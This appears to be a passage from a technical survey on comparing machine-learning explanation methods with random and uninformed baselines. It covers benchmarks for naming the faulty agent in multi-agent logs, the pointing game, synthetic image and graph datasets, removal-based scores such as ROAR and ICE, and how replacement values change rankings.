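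The all-at-once method was the best at naming the agent, but in the generated teams' runs it did worse than random at naming the step. When the methods weren't given the correct answer, all three scored below random at naming the step in those runs. Zhang and colleagues write that every method beat random at naming the agent, but step-by-step judging without the answer scored 26.02% on the generated teams' runs, below random's 29.10%. With 126 runs, that three-point gap could easily be noise.

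The all-at-once method names the right agent 54% of the time on the generated teams and 55% on the hand-crafted one. After correction for chance, its scores are 0.36 and 0.49. But the 12% chance level for the hand-crafted team looks too low. A uniform guess among five agents is right 20% of the time, and excluding agents that took no part in a run would raise that rate. With a 20% chance level, the corrected score is 0.44, still higher than on the generated teams.

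Uniform guessing is also a weak baseline here. Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made the decisive error more often than any other agent, and all three methods selected it most often. An explainer that always selected this agent would beat uniform guessing without using the log.

Zhang and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it fell within a few steps of the labelled one. With a margin of five steps, the all-at-once method's accuracy rose from about 4% to 43% on the hand-crafted team's runs. They left out the generated teams because runs of ten steps or fewer would inflate the scores. In a run of five steps, for example, every guess falls within the margin. Wide margins also help guessing in longer runs. If the error is equally likely to be at any step of a 30-step run, a random guess lands within five steps of it a third of the time.

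### Results from 2026

Later papers measured the random baseline again and got different values. For steps in the generated teams' runs, Zhang and colleagues had 19.06%, while *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.08% and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.40%. Jin and colleagues excluded two runs and counted only the agents' own actions as candidates, but chance variation may account for much of the remaining difference. Binary search without the correct answer scored 16.59%, which is below the original random figure but above the two later ones. Both later papers drew random guesses several times and averaged the results, but averaging one divided by the number of steps over all the runs would have given the exact chance level without any draws.

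Zhu and colleagues also repeated the GPT-4o experiments. When the judge was not given the correct answer, all-at-once judging again did worse than random at naming the right step, scoring 11.90% for the generated teams and 2.87% for the hand-crafted one. Their own method, StepFinder, trains a small neural network to score each step and reached 29.63% and 22.99%, respectively. ReCast also trains a network, but on the internal activations of a language model that reads the log. Jin and colleagues compared ReCast with newer judges on newer benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named the right step.

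| Benchmark | Random | GPT-5.6 Luna, all-at-once | GPT-5.6 Luna, step-by-step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated | 16.40 | 27.42 | 31.99 | 45.43 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 5.75 | 18.39 | 18.97 | 33.33 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.55 | 14.90 | 29.41 | 35.69 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.93 | 8.15 | 15.93 | 27.04 |
| AFTraj-2K | 11.45 | 19.02 | 54.40 | 84.05 |
| Who&When Pro | 25.69 | 33.33 | 63.58 | 91.42 |

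ReCast's raw scores on the two parts of Who&When differ by 12 points, but its chance-corrected scores are 0.35 and 0.29. About half of the raw difference therefore comes from the generated runs being easier to guess.

Who&When Pro is the largest of these benchmarks, with 1,251 test runs, and also the easiest to guess. Many of its runs are much shorter than the average of 5.9 steps, so random guessing does better than the 17% that average would suggest. The coding runs average three steps, so a guess is right about a third of the time. Several methods did worse than random. Qwen3.5-27B, another language model, scored 21.10% when it judged each whole run at once. MASPrism, which looks for steps to which a language model assigns low probability, scored 10.87%, although it had scored 33.87% on the generated runs of Who&When, twice the random score.

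ReCast's 91.42% also calls for some caution. Who&When Pro inserted an error into a run that had succeeded and kept the result if the run then failed. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast, but not the language models, on other runs from the same benchmark, so ReCast may partly have learned what inserted errors look like.

### Unclear labels as an explanation

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that near-random results on Who&When come from the benchmark and not from the language models. For its own benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and just one expert marked 56.1% of them. If several steps are defensible but the benchmark accepts only one, a competent method loses points for reasonable answers,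 and its score can fall towards chance. A random explainer's expected score doesn't change, because it is equally likely to pick any step.

In and colleagues score rankings of steps with nDCG, which rewards placing the steps with the most marks near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. For the top five places, a random ranking scored 0.13 on hand-crafted runs, which average 33 steps, and 0.31 on automatically generated runs, which average eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and 0.79, respectively, and o3-mini scored 0.39 on the automatically generated runs. Under a variant of nDCG that puts less weight on agreement between the experts, o3-mini scored 0.409, slightly below the random ranking's 0.415.

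These results support the claim that language models can do better than chance at this task, but they don't show that the labels were the main problem. Jin and colleagues used newer models than GPT-4o, ran each one three times and changed the scoring as well as the labels. In their comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna beat random on Who&When with the original labels. On Who&When Pro, two of the three language models still scored no better than about random when judging all the steps at once. Unclear labels are unlikely to explain that result, because the benchmark's builders know which step they altered.

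### When a tie reflects the benchmark

A tie with random is evidence against a method only if the benchmark leaves room to do better. On Flickr, random removal usually achieved the best possible score, so there was almost no room. There was much more on MNIST, where Grad-Cos passed the identical class test 99% of the time and influence functions passed it 9% of the time. The best score any method has reached roughly indicates how much room there is, although a low best score might also mean that nobody has found a good method yet.

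An average score can hide how much better than random an explainer does on examples with many candidates. Suppose 90 examples have two candidates each and ten have 50, with one correct candidate in each example. Random guessing scores 45%. An explainer that guesses on the 90 examples but is always right on the other ten scores 55%, which looks only modestly better. On those ten examples alone, it scores 100% against 2% for random guessing. Reporting scores separately by number of candidates would reveal this difference. In Ramon and colleagues' study, it would also have shown that the Fraud comparison contained only examples with few candidates.

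## Choosing uninformed explainers that are harder to beat than random noise

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, choosing the training image with the most similar pixels passed the identical class test 93% of the time without using the model. An explainer that scored 60% would be far above the 10% chance level but far below this baseline.

Such rules work because the correct answers in a benchmark tend to follow patterns. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the frame, objects have outlines, and the part of a graph that matters is often close to the node in question. Uniform random scores don't follow these patterns, so beating them is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model.

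### Pointing at the centre

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game along with a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. Each map had to point to within 15 pixels of an object of a named category. The centre was a hit 69.5% of the time on the 4,952 photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. It scored only 27.7% on COCO, where many photographs contain several categories of object and the centre can't be a hit for all of them.

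Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established explainer that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did worse than the centre baseline. It scored 68.1% on VOC with one network and 72.8% with another.

Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a difficult subset that leaves out images with large, easy objects. In these images, the boxes around the named category cover less than a quarter of the picture, and at least one other category is present. A random pixel would therefore land in a box less than 25% of the time, or somewhat more often with the margin. Always choosing the centre still scored 42.6% on the difficult VOC images.

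*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) repeated the comparison with newer explainers. The paper's own method looks for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred. The table shows accuracy in percent for one network, ResNet50.

| Explainer | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
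|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Deconvolution | 68.6 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| Gradient | 72.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 77.2 | 59.4 | 42.1 | 35.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.9 | 78.7 | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 90.7 | 82.1 | 58.5 | 53.6 |

Deconvolution, a backward pass that discards negative signals at each ReLU, scores below the centre baseline on the full VOC set and barely above it elsewhere. Its score also depends on the implementation. On another network, VGG16, deconvolution scored 67.5% in this study and 75.5% in the earlier one, where Zhang and colleagues used an improved version and blurred the maps.

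If the centre's score replaces the chance level in the chance-corrected score, the result is the minimum share of the centre's misses that a method must get right. On VOC, Grad-CAM scores 90.4% and the centre scores 69.6%. Even if Grad-CAM is right in every case where the centre is right, it must also be right in another 20.8% of cases, which is 68% of the 30.4% that the centre misses. The minimum is only 9% for gradient maps and zero for deconvolution. On the difficult images, it is 69% for Grad-CAM and 25% for gradient maps, so the full set makes gradient maps look weaker than they are.

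Always choosing the centre is probably not the strongest uninformed rule for photographs. Guided Backpropagation beats it on all four sets, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps don't depend on the learned weights and resemble the output of an edge detector. An edge detector might therefore also beat the centre, but neither pointing-game study included one.

### Drawing a box in the centre

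A centred rule also does well when the explainer has to outline the whole object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) re-tested six methods that locate objects with classifiers trained only on image labels. The oldest, class activation mapping (CAM), is the forerunner of Grad-CAM. For each map, the study drew the tightest box around the largest connected patch of pixels above a threshold. A box was correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

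The centre baseline is a map that is brightest in the middle and fades evenly outwards, so each threshold gives a centred box of a different size. The study used the best threshold for each method, including this baseline. The box at that threshold can fit many objects. For example, a centred box that fills half the image counts as correct for any object box with the same shape and centre that fills between a quarter of the image and all of it.

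The table shows scores in percent, averaged over three networks for every row except the centre. CUB is a collection of bird photographs. On OpenImages, the score is average precision over pixels instead of the share of correct boxes.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the six methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
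| Network trained on a few marked objects | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

CAM beats the centre baseline by 9 to 13 points, but none of the five later methods improves on CAM by more than 0.2 points on average across the three datasets. On the bird photographs, Hide-and-Seek, a later method, scored 57.7% with one network, which is below the centre baseline even after tuning. When the study chose training settings at random, 66% of the runs on birds scored below the baseline.

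The network in the last row learned to mark objects directly from the few labelled images per class that the other methods used for tuning. It doesn't use the classifier, so it is also an uninformed explainer, yet it outscores every method that does use one. On birds, it beats the best of them by 21 points. A method can therefore get a high localisation score just by learning where objects are.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop, the best explainer in the pointing game, may do worse than a centred box on this task. Zhang and colleagues also used it to draw boxes on ImageNet, where its accuracy was 43.0% (an error of 57.0%). The centred box had an accuracy of 52.5%, although the two studies used different images and chose their thresholds differently. The contrastive method subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which tends to leave only the most distinctive part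 of the animal. That part is enough for a hit in the pointing game but too small to produce an accurate box around the whole animal.

Even a rule this simple needs a precise description, because the width of the centred map affects its score. Software tries a fixed list of thresholds, so different widths produce different sets of boxes. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) points out that the width shouldn't matter if every threshold could be tried, because some threshold gives any desired box. The paper sets the standard deviation to a quarter of the image's width.

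### Edges and input values

Varying the object's position defeats the centre rule but not an edge detector. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested this with synthetic 64 by 64 pixel images. Each image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In most versions of the task, the classifier has to tell a T-shape from an L-shape, and the correct explanation is the set of pixels the shapes occupy.

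Sixteen explainers were compared with four uninformed ones. Two of the four were edge detectors. The Sobel filter measures how steeply brightness changes, and the Laplace filter responds where that slope changes abruptly. The third was uniform noise, and the fourth used the input's pixel values as importance scores.

Two of the scores have very different chance levels. The first is the share of all importance that falls on the shapes, which for uniform noise equals the share of the image they occupy. That is 12.5% for two shapes made of 8-by-8 blocks and 1.6% for one shape made of 4-by-4 blocks, or somewhat more once the edges have been smoothed. The second is based on the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the importance to place it all on the shapes. Clark and colleagues divide this distance by the image's diagonal and subtract the result from 1. A score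 of 0 would require moving all the importance from one corner to the opposite one, so noise scores much higher. For a very small shape, evenly spread importance would score about 0.73 if the shape is in the centre and 0.46 if it is in a corner. A score of 0.7 would therefore be slightly worse than noise for a central shape but much better than noise for one in a corner.

In several versions of the task, the uninformed explainers matched or beat some of the real ones. The Laplace filter did best, outscoring nearly all the real explainers in two versions with a smoothly varying background. In one version, a single shape appeared at a random position and rotation. In the other, both shapes appeared in fixed places, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether they were both lighter or both darker. A smooth background has few abrupt changes in brightness,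 so the filter presumably responded mostly to the shapes' outlines. On a background of independent random pixels, it would respond almost everywhere.

Clark and colleagues advise caution about the version with moving shapes, because they had to make the shapes more conspicuous than real objects usually are for the networks to learn the task. The shapes had a weight of 0.375 in the mixture with the smooth background, compared with 0.02 in the simplest version.

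The benchmark also penalises explainers for highlighting suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no association with the class on their own but help the model remove noise. For example, the model can use a background pixel to estimate the background brightness behind a shape and subtract it. Clark and colleagues count importance assigned to this pixel as an error, because many users expect an explanation to show what is related to the class. But if the model uses the pixel, an explainer that highlights it may be describing the model correctly. An explainer that loses to the Laplace filter on this benchmark is therefore poor at finding the shapes, but it may still be faithful to the model.

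*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that runs submitted explainers on XAI-TRIS and related datasets and ranks them on a leaderboard. It summarizes earlier results in which popular explainers often struggled to beat random baselines and could do worse than edge detection. Including the uninformed explainers on the leaderboard would show whether each new method beats them.

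### Neighbours in a graph

The most widely used synthetic benchmarks for graph explainers attach small patterns, such as five nodes joined in the shape of a house, to a random graph. The model learns to classify each node by its place in the pattern, for example as the roof. The correct explanation for a node is the house that contains it.

Every node in a house motif is at most two steps from every other, so picking the nodes closest to the target recovers most of the ground-truth explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their argument, an explainer can score well by returning trivial results, such as a node's nearest neighbours or its personalised PageRank scores, that have no connection to the model's reasoning. Personalised PageRank scores each node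 by how often it is visited on a random walk that starts at the target node and keeps jumping back to it.

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared these rules with real explainers. On the synthetic graphs, personalised PageRank gave the most accurate explanations, while gradient maps were among the least accurate on every dataset. But on ten real datasets, including citation networks and links between Wikipedia pages, gradient maps had the best overall score and PageRank failed to find the important parts of the graph.

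The two results are not directly comparable, because the real datasets have no known correct explanations. On those datasets, Amara and colleagues measured whether the prediction changed when they removed the explanation and whether it stayed the same when they kept only the explanation. PageRank did reasonably well only on the second measure. Even so, earlier papers had reported accuracies of 0.85 or more for many explainers on the synthetic graphs, and those figures look less impressive when a rule that never uses the model scores highest.

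Even uniform guessing does well on some of these benchmarks. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) reports that a random explainer was surprisingly accurate on two datasets built from trees, because it had few nodes to choose from. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says that a random node or edge can recover the correct explanation in some existing datasets, and offers a new collection designed to avoid this problem.

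### Lists, and random choices of the right size

When the candidates come in a list, the simplest rules are to choose the first one or the one that is most often correct, such as the web-browsing agent in Who&When.

A random explainer can also be too weak a baseline because its output doesn't look like a real explanation. Explainers return different numbers of edges by default, and one that returns more will find more of the correct ones by chance. Amara and colleagues removed this advantage on the real datasets by keeping only the top ten edges from every explainer, including the random one.

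For images, the arrangement of the scores matters as well. Shuffling a map's scores among its pixels keeps their values but breaks up patches of high scores. This makes no difference in the pointing game, which uses only the highest-scoring pixel. But when a benchmark draws a box around the largest patch, the box for a shuffled map is either tiny or covers almost the whole image, depending on the threshold. Shifting the map by a random distance and wrapping it around the edges gives a fairer comparison, because it keeps the number of highlighted pixels and most of their arrangement.

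Another option is to give each image the map computed for a different image. The map then contains no information about its new image, although this isn't strictly an uninformed explainer, because the map still depends on the model. If the swapped maps score as well as the originals, the score comes from something the images have in common, such as subjects in the middle of the frame.

### Building a rule for a new benchmark

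The first step is to list what someone could know about the correct explanations without access to the model. One example is a dataset in EXACT's planned collection, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also uses as a test. Its images are slices of healthy brain scans with three to five artificial lesions added, and the model must classify the lesions as round or irregular. The correct explanation is the region the lesions cover.

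Anyone can see without the model that the lesions are pale, have edges and always lie inside the brain. Up to 55% of a slice is black, so an explainer that picks random pixels only from the rest can be about twice as accurate as one that picks from the whole image. Choosing the brightest pixels inside the brain, or bright pixels next to an edge, may be more accurate still.

The second step is to select the best of these rules on examples held out from the final comparison, so that selection doesn't inflate its score. The rule should get the same help as the real methods. Zhang and colleagues used separate images to choose which network layer to read, and Fong and colleagues used smaller regions on COCO because its objects are smaller. A rule may reasonably use similar information, for instance to set the size of a centred box.

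The final report should then give the scores of the random explainer, the rule and the real explainer. The random score is still useful because comparing it with the rule's score shows how many points an explainer can gain without using the model. On the difficult VOC images, choosing the centre probably beats choosing a random pixel by more than ten points, even allowing for the margin around the boxes.

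### When the rule and the model agree

A rule may score well because it matches what the model does. If a classifier recognises a dog in the middle of a photograph, a correct explanation will point to the middle. A graph network with two layers can use only nodes within two steps of the target, so any correct explanation will point to nearby nodes. An explainer that ties with the rule may therefore still be right, but the benchmark can't distinguish a faithful explanation from a guess based on position.

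Losing to the rule is also inconclusive if the benchmark's answer differs from what the model uses. Faber and colleagues describe a model that distinguishes pattern A from pattern B. It might detect only B and predict A by default, in which case no faithful explainer would highlight A. A model might also need only part of a pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and triangle inside it. An explainer that returned only the triangle could be right about the model and still score lower than PageRank, which returns more of the house.

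Examples on which the rule and the model should disagree can show whether an explainer does more than follow the rule. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the centre rule picks the same location for both classes, while a good explainer should pick the cat for one and the dog for the other. The difficult subset of the pointing game works partly because every image in it contains a second category. EXACT also includes 8-by-8 images that each mix two blobs that carry the class with two equally large blobs that don't. A rule based on pixel values should highlight both pairs, so an explanation that beats it should highlight only the class-related pair. However, the two patterns overlap in one corner, so the irrelevant blobs also act as suppressors, which the model can use to clean up the signal there.

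Faber and colleagues built three graph benchmarks to rule out trivial explanations and the other problems they had identified. Two explainers designed for graphs did poorly on these benchmarks, gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

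## Comparing with random removal when the score depends on deleting parts of the input

The centre rule gets the same pointing-game score whatever model the benchmark uses, because the score is based on object locations that people have marked. Removal-based scores have no marked answers, so a random explainer's score depends on how removing parts of a particular input changes a particular model's output. For some models, removing almost any part changes the output a lot.

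### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*RISE* (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores for images. Each is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as the benchmark removes or restores pixels, so a good explainer has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

*ERASER* (2019) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the class the model predicted for the whole text drops when the selected words are removed. Sufficiency is the drop in that probability when all the other words are removed. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Evaluations often average over several selection sizes. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, selects 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, rounding up.

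Suppose a text has four words and only one matters. The model's probability is 0.9 with that word and 0.1 without it. An explainer that selects this word gets a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0. Selecting a word at random gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.2 and an average sufficiency of 0.6. If the words are deleted one at a time, the deletion score is 0.2 for an explainer that ranks the important word first and 0.5 on average for a random order.

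### Why random removal can score high

In real data, the gap between a good explainer and a random one is often much smaller than this. One reason is that the damaged input is unlike anything the model saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the original network must have failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. That failure would improve the random explainer's deletion score.

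The same thing happens with graphs. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) measured how well a network kept its prediction when given only the explanation. On one synthetic dataset, random explanations scored highest. On a dataset built from handwritten digits, the highest score went to an explainer that deliberately reversed the correct answer. The networks had not been trained on such fragments, so their predictions were weak evidence of which parts of a graph they normally use.

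Random removal also does well when the remaining parts carry the same information as the removed ones. Suppose two of the four words matter and either one is enough to keep the probability at 0.9. Removing one word changes nothing, so a perfect explainer and a random one both get a comprehensiveness of 0. Keeping one random word preserves the prediction half the time, which improves the random explainer's average sufficiency from 0.6 to 0.4. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels are similar. When Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them and then retrained the model, its accuracy was similar across explainers.

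Finally, a short input has few parts to remove, which explains the ties on Ramon and colleagues' Flickr data. Large selections cause a similar problem. For a 20-word text, Delaunay's five percentages give selections of one, two, four and ten words, and a random set of ten includes any given word half the time.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. ROAR computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers and variants on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination.

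Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every removal percentage, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. But two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared (which squares the scores before averaging them) and VarGrad (which uses their variance), did far better than random removal.

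Squaring the basic explainers' scores, without any averaging, made them slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some scores are negative, so part of the poor result came from ranking strongly negative pixels as the least important, not from the gradients themselves.

A retrained network may also use different information from the original. Hooker and colleagues illustrate the need for retraining with a linear model and 16 features, only four of which are related to the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model's accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to go. They conclude that scoring without retraining can make the worst ranking look good. However, all 16 features in this example share a noise term. The original model can use the 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it, so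 removing them may have lowered its accuracy because it used them. ROAR shows which features a retrained model can do without, but the original model may have relied on some of them.

The score also depends on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random explainers on photographs of birds. A model retrained after removing 90% of the pixels at random reached 62% accuracy, compared with 5% after removing a single random rectangle of the same total size. Scattered removal leaves nearby pixels that carry similar information, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird. An explainer that marks compact regions can therefore score better than random pixel removal without using the model.

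Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real explainers. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. The count was 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce some of its biases. A better score therefore need not mean a better explanation. If an image has two pixels and the first alone determines the label, a map that always ranks the first pixel highest contains no information about any model, but deleting that pixel removes everything a retrained model could use.

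This weakens the evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The two methods may have found the right objects, but some of their lead over random pixels probably came from the shape of the regions they removed. Random patches of similar size and shape would have been a stronger baseline.

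### Random edges in graphs

Amara and colleagues adapted this approach to graph networks. They removed the highest-ranked edges and fine-tuned the existing network on the reduced graphs instead of retraining from scratch. Five of their six datasets came with a known correct explanation. On all of those except Benzene, a set of molecules, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the correct explanation.

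They suggest that the informative edges are strongly correlated, so removing a few of them causes most of the drop in performance. Suppose the model recognises a pattern only when all six of its edges are present, and the graph has 100 edges. Removing ten edges at random breaks the pattern 48% of the time. A perfect explainer breaks it every time, but removing any one of the six edges would be enough.

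The size of the correct explanation also limits what such a comparison can show. In the molecule dataset MUTAG, the correct explanation covers only 3.9% of the edges, so if the benchmark removes 10%, about six in ten of the edges removed under the correct ranking are arbitrary. As the percentage rises, the curves for the correct and random rankings must converge. Amara and colleagues therefore compare explainers at a threshold close to the size of the correct explanation. On a synthetic dataset where the correct patterns cover 6.5% of the edges, accuracy fell sharply after 10% removal with the correct ranking, but only after 20% with the random one.

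Several real explainers removed less useful information than random choice did, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, which scores each part by removing it on its own. GNNExplainer and a few others were roughly level with both the random and the correct rankings. On the digit graphs, accuracy changed by only about a percentage point whichever edges were missing, so a tie there is little evidence about any explainer.

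### ICE: random word sets of the same size

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison with a random baseline into the score, without retraining the model. They argue that retraining evaluates a different model, while someone auditing a deployed system needs to know about the one in use.

ICE takes the words an explainer ranks highest, normally the top 20%, and keeps only those. It measures how much of the prediction survives with the normalised score retention (NSR):

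NSR = (score with only the selected words − score with an empty text) / (score with the whole text − score with an empty text)

An NSR of 1 means the selected words preserve the full prediction, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. ICE draws 50 random sets with the same number of words and computes the NSR of each. The win rate is the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the explanation.

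In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model classifies the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50. The explainer selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone score 0.72, so the NSR is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The pair scores higher than 46 of 50 random pairs, a win rate of 92%.

The second version of the test replaces the unselected words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. The input is now "gorgeous a seductive an", and the model's score is 0.61. The NSR drops to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The explanation is the same in both cases, but Basu and Chakraborty call the first result "faithful" and the second only "weakly faithful", even though they count any win rate above 60% as faithful.

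ICE also gives a p-value, which estimates how often a random set would do at least as well as the explanation:

p = (1 + number of random sets scoring at least as high) / (M + 1)

M is the number of random sets. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the explanation counts as one of the draws, which means p can never be zero. If 46 of 50 random pairs score lower than the explanation, p = 5/51, or about 0.10. If 34 of 50 score lower, a 68% win rate, p = 17/51, or about 0.33. Neither result would meet the usual 0.05 threshold for a single sentence.

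No pair of words in this phrase could reliably meet that criterion. Five words form only ten pairs, so one random draw in ten is expected to match the explainer's own pair, and a tie doesn't count as a win. Even the best pair would therefore be expected to win at most 90% of the time, and a comparison with all ten pairs could not give a p-value below 0.10. Because of these ties, a random explainer would also be expected to win at most 45% of the time on this phrase, not 50%. Ties quickly become rare in longer texts, since there are 4,845 ways to choose four words from 20.

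### What ICE found

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets with two explainers. One explainer used gradients and the other used attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different words. When they deleted the unselected words, the explanations had a win rate below 50% in 18 of the 56 settings, 14 with gradients and 4 with attention.

The reason for a poor result is sometimes obvious. For one film review, the gradient explainer chose the word "a" and ignored the adjectives, and it beat none of the random sets. But "worse than random" overstates the result in many of the 18 settings, since half had win rates between 45% and 50% and only two were below 40%. Rewording the prompt can change the win rate by more than these differences. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient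 explainer's win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three versions of the prompt.

A separate experiment compared ICE with ERASER-style scores. It covered 120 settings with ten larger models and, instead of words, removed sentences from the models' written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty counted a raw comprehensiveness above 0.5, or an ICE win rate above 55%, as a positive result. The two measures disagreed in 53 settings (44%), and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. For example, one Llama model had a raw score of 0.96 on a news-classification task but beat only 36% of the random sets, since removing almost any sentences changed its answer.

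The 44% depends on the two thresholds, which Basu and Chakraborty chose. ERASER doesn't set 0.5 as a passing score. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number, because it shows that a high raw score often didn't depend on which sentences the explainer had picked.

### Do longer texts give better results?

Basu and Chakraborty describe several findings in terms of short and long texts. The table shows the attention explainer's win rates, in percent, averaged over the seven models.

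| Dataset | Type of text | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Short film-review excerpts | 57 | 53 |
| IMDB | Long film reviews | 69 | 74 |
| e-SNLI | Short sentence pairs | 73 | 66 |
| AG News | Short news items | 56 | 54 |

The task and the removal method affect the results about as much as length seems to. When the words are deleted, e-SNLI is ahead of IMDB, but when they are replaced, IMDB is ahead. If length were the main factor, the long IMDB reviews should be clearly ahead of all three short datasets.

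The two film-review datasets make a better comparison because the task is the same. Win rates are higher on the long reviews with both methods, which is consistent with random choice being weaker when there are more candidates. But the texts differ in other ways, and GPT-2's win rate with deletion fell from 61% on the short reviews to 44% on the long ones. Results for BERT, an older language model, are also evidence against a simple effect of length. None of four explainers significantly beat random sets on any example from BoolQ or MultiRC, two datasets of questions about whole passages.

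A cleaner test would group examples from one dataset by length, or shorten the same reviews to different lengths. Basu and Chakraborty ran a similar control for language, which showed how much the choice of texts can matter. GPT-2's win rate was 16% on reviews originally written in French and 38% on English reviews translated into French.

### How the replacement value changes the verdict

A benchmark that removes part of an image or of a data row has to fill the gap with something, and some choices favour particular explainers. *Back to the Baseline* proves this for linear models. If the benchmark replaces features with zero, the explainers with the best deletion score include gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. If it adds random noise to each feature instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best.

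The earlier example of a person's two investments shows why. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 1,050, and setting the second to zero changes it by 100. But adding a small amount to the second changes the output almost ten times as much as adding the same amount to the first. Different replacements test different properties of the model, so which explainer is correct depends on the replacement.

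*Back to the Baseline* also compared more than 15 explainers on ImageNet using 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including grey, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but about 80% of that score came from images far outside the training data, so stability here doesn't indicate reliability. The replacements that removed the most information also tended to produce the images least like the training data.

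Filling the gap with realistic content can still give a correct explanation a poor score. If a classifier relies on snow, as in the wolf and husky example, an image generator filling in the missing background may well add more snow, and the prediction won't change. *Back to the Baseline* proposes filling the gap with an image computed separately for each model, designed so that the model's last layer receives no signal. This gave a better trade-off than the fixed replacements, but the test then differs between models.

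In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) suggest a way to spot a bad replacement in tabular data. They train a second model on shuffled labels, so it has nothing real to learn, and use its accuracy as a floor. If removing features lowers the original model's accuracy below this floor, the replacement has probably done more than remove information. Replacing each value with the most distant one available often caused this, while medians and values drawn from other rows rarely did. They also add random columns to the data. Once an explainer's ranking reaches these columns, the rest of the curve is a poor measure of the explainer's quality.

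The explainer often needs its own reference value, and this choice also affects how far it outperforms random removal. Averaged over the experiments, the area between the random curve and the explainers' curve was 0.037 when the explainers compared each row with its nearest neighbours and 0.229 when they compared it with rows from the opposite class.

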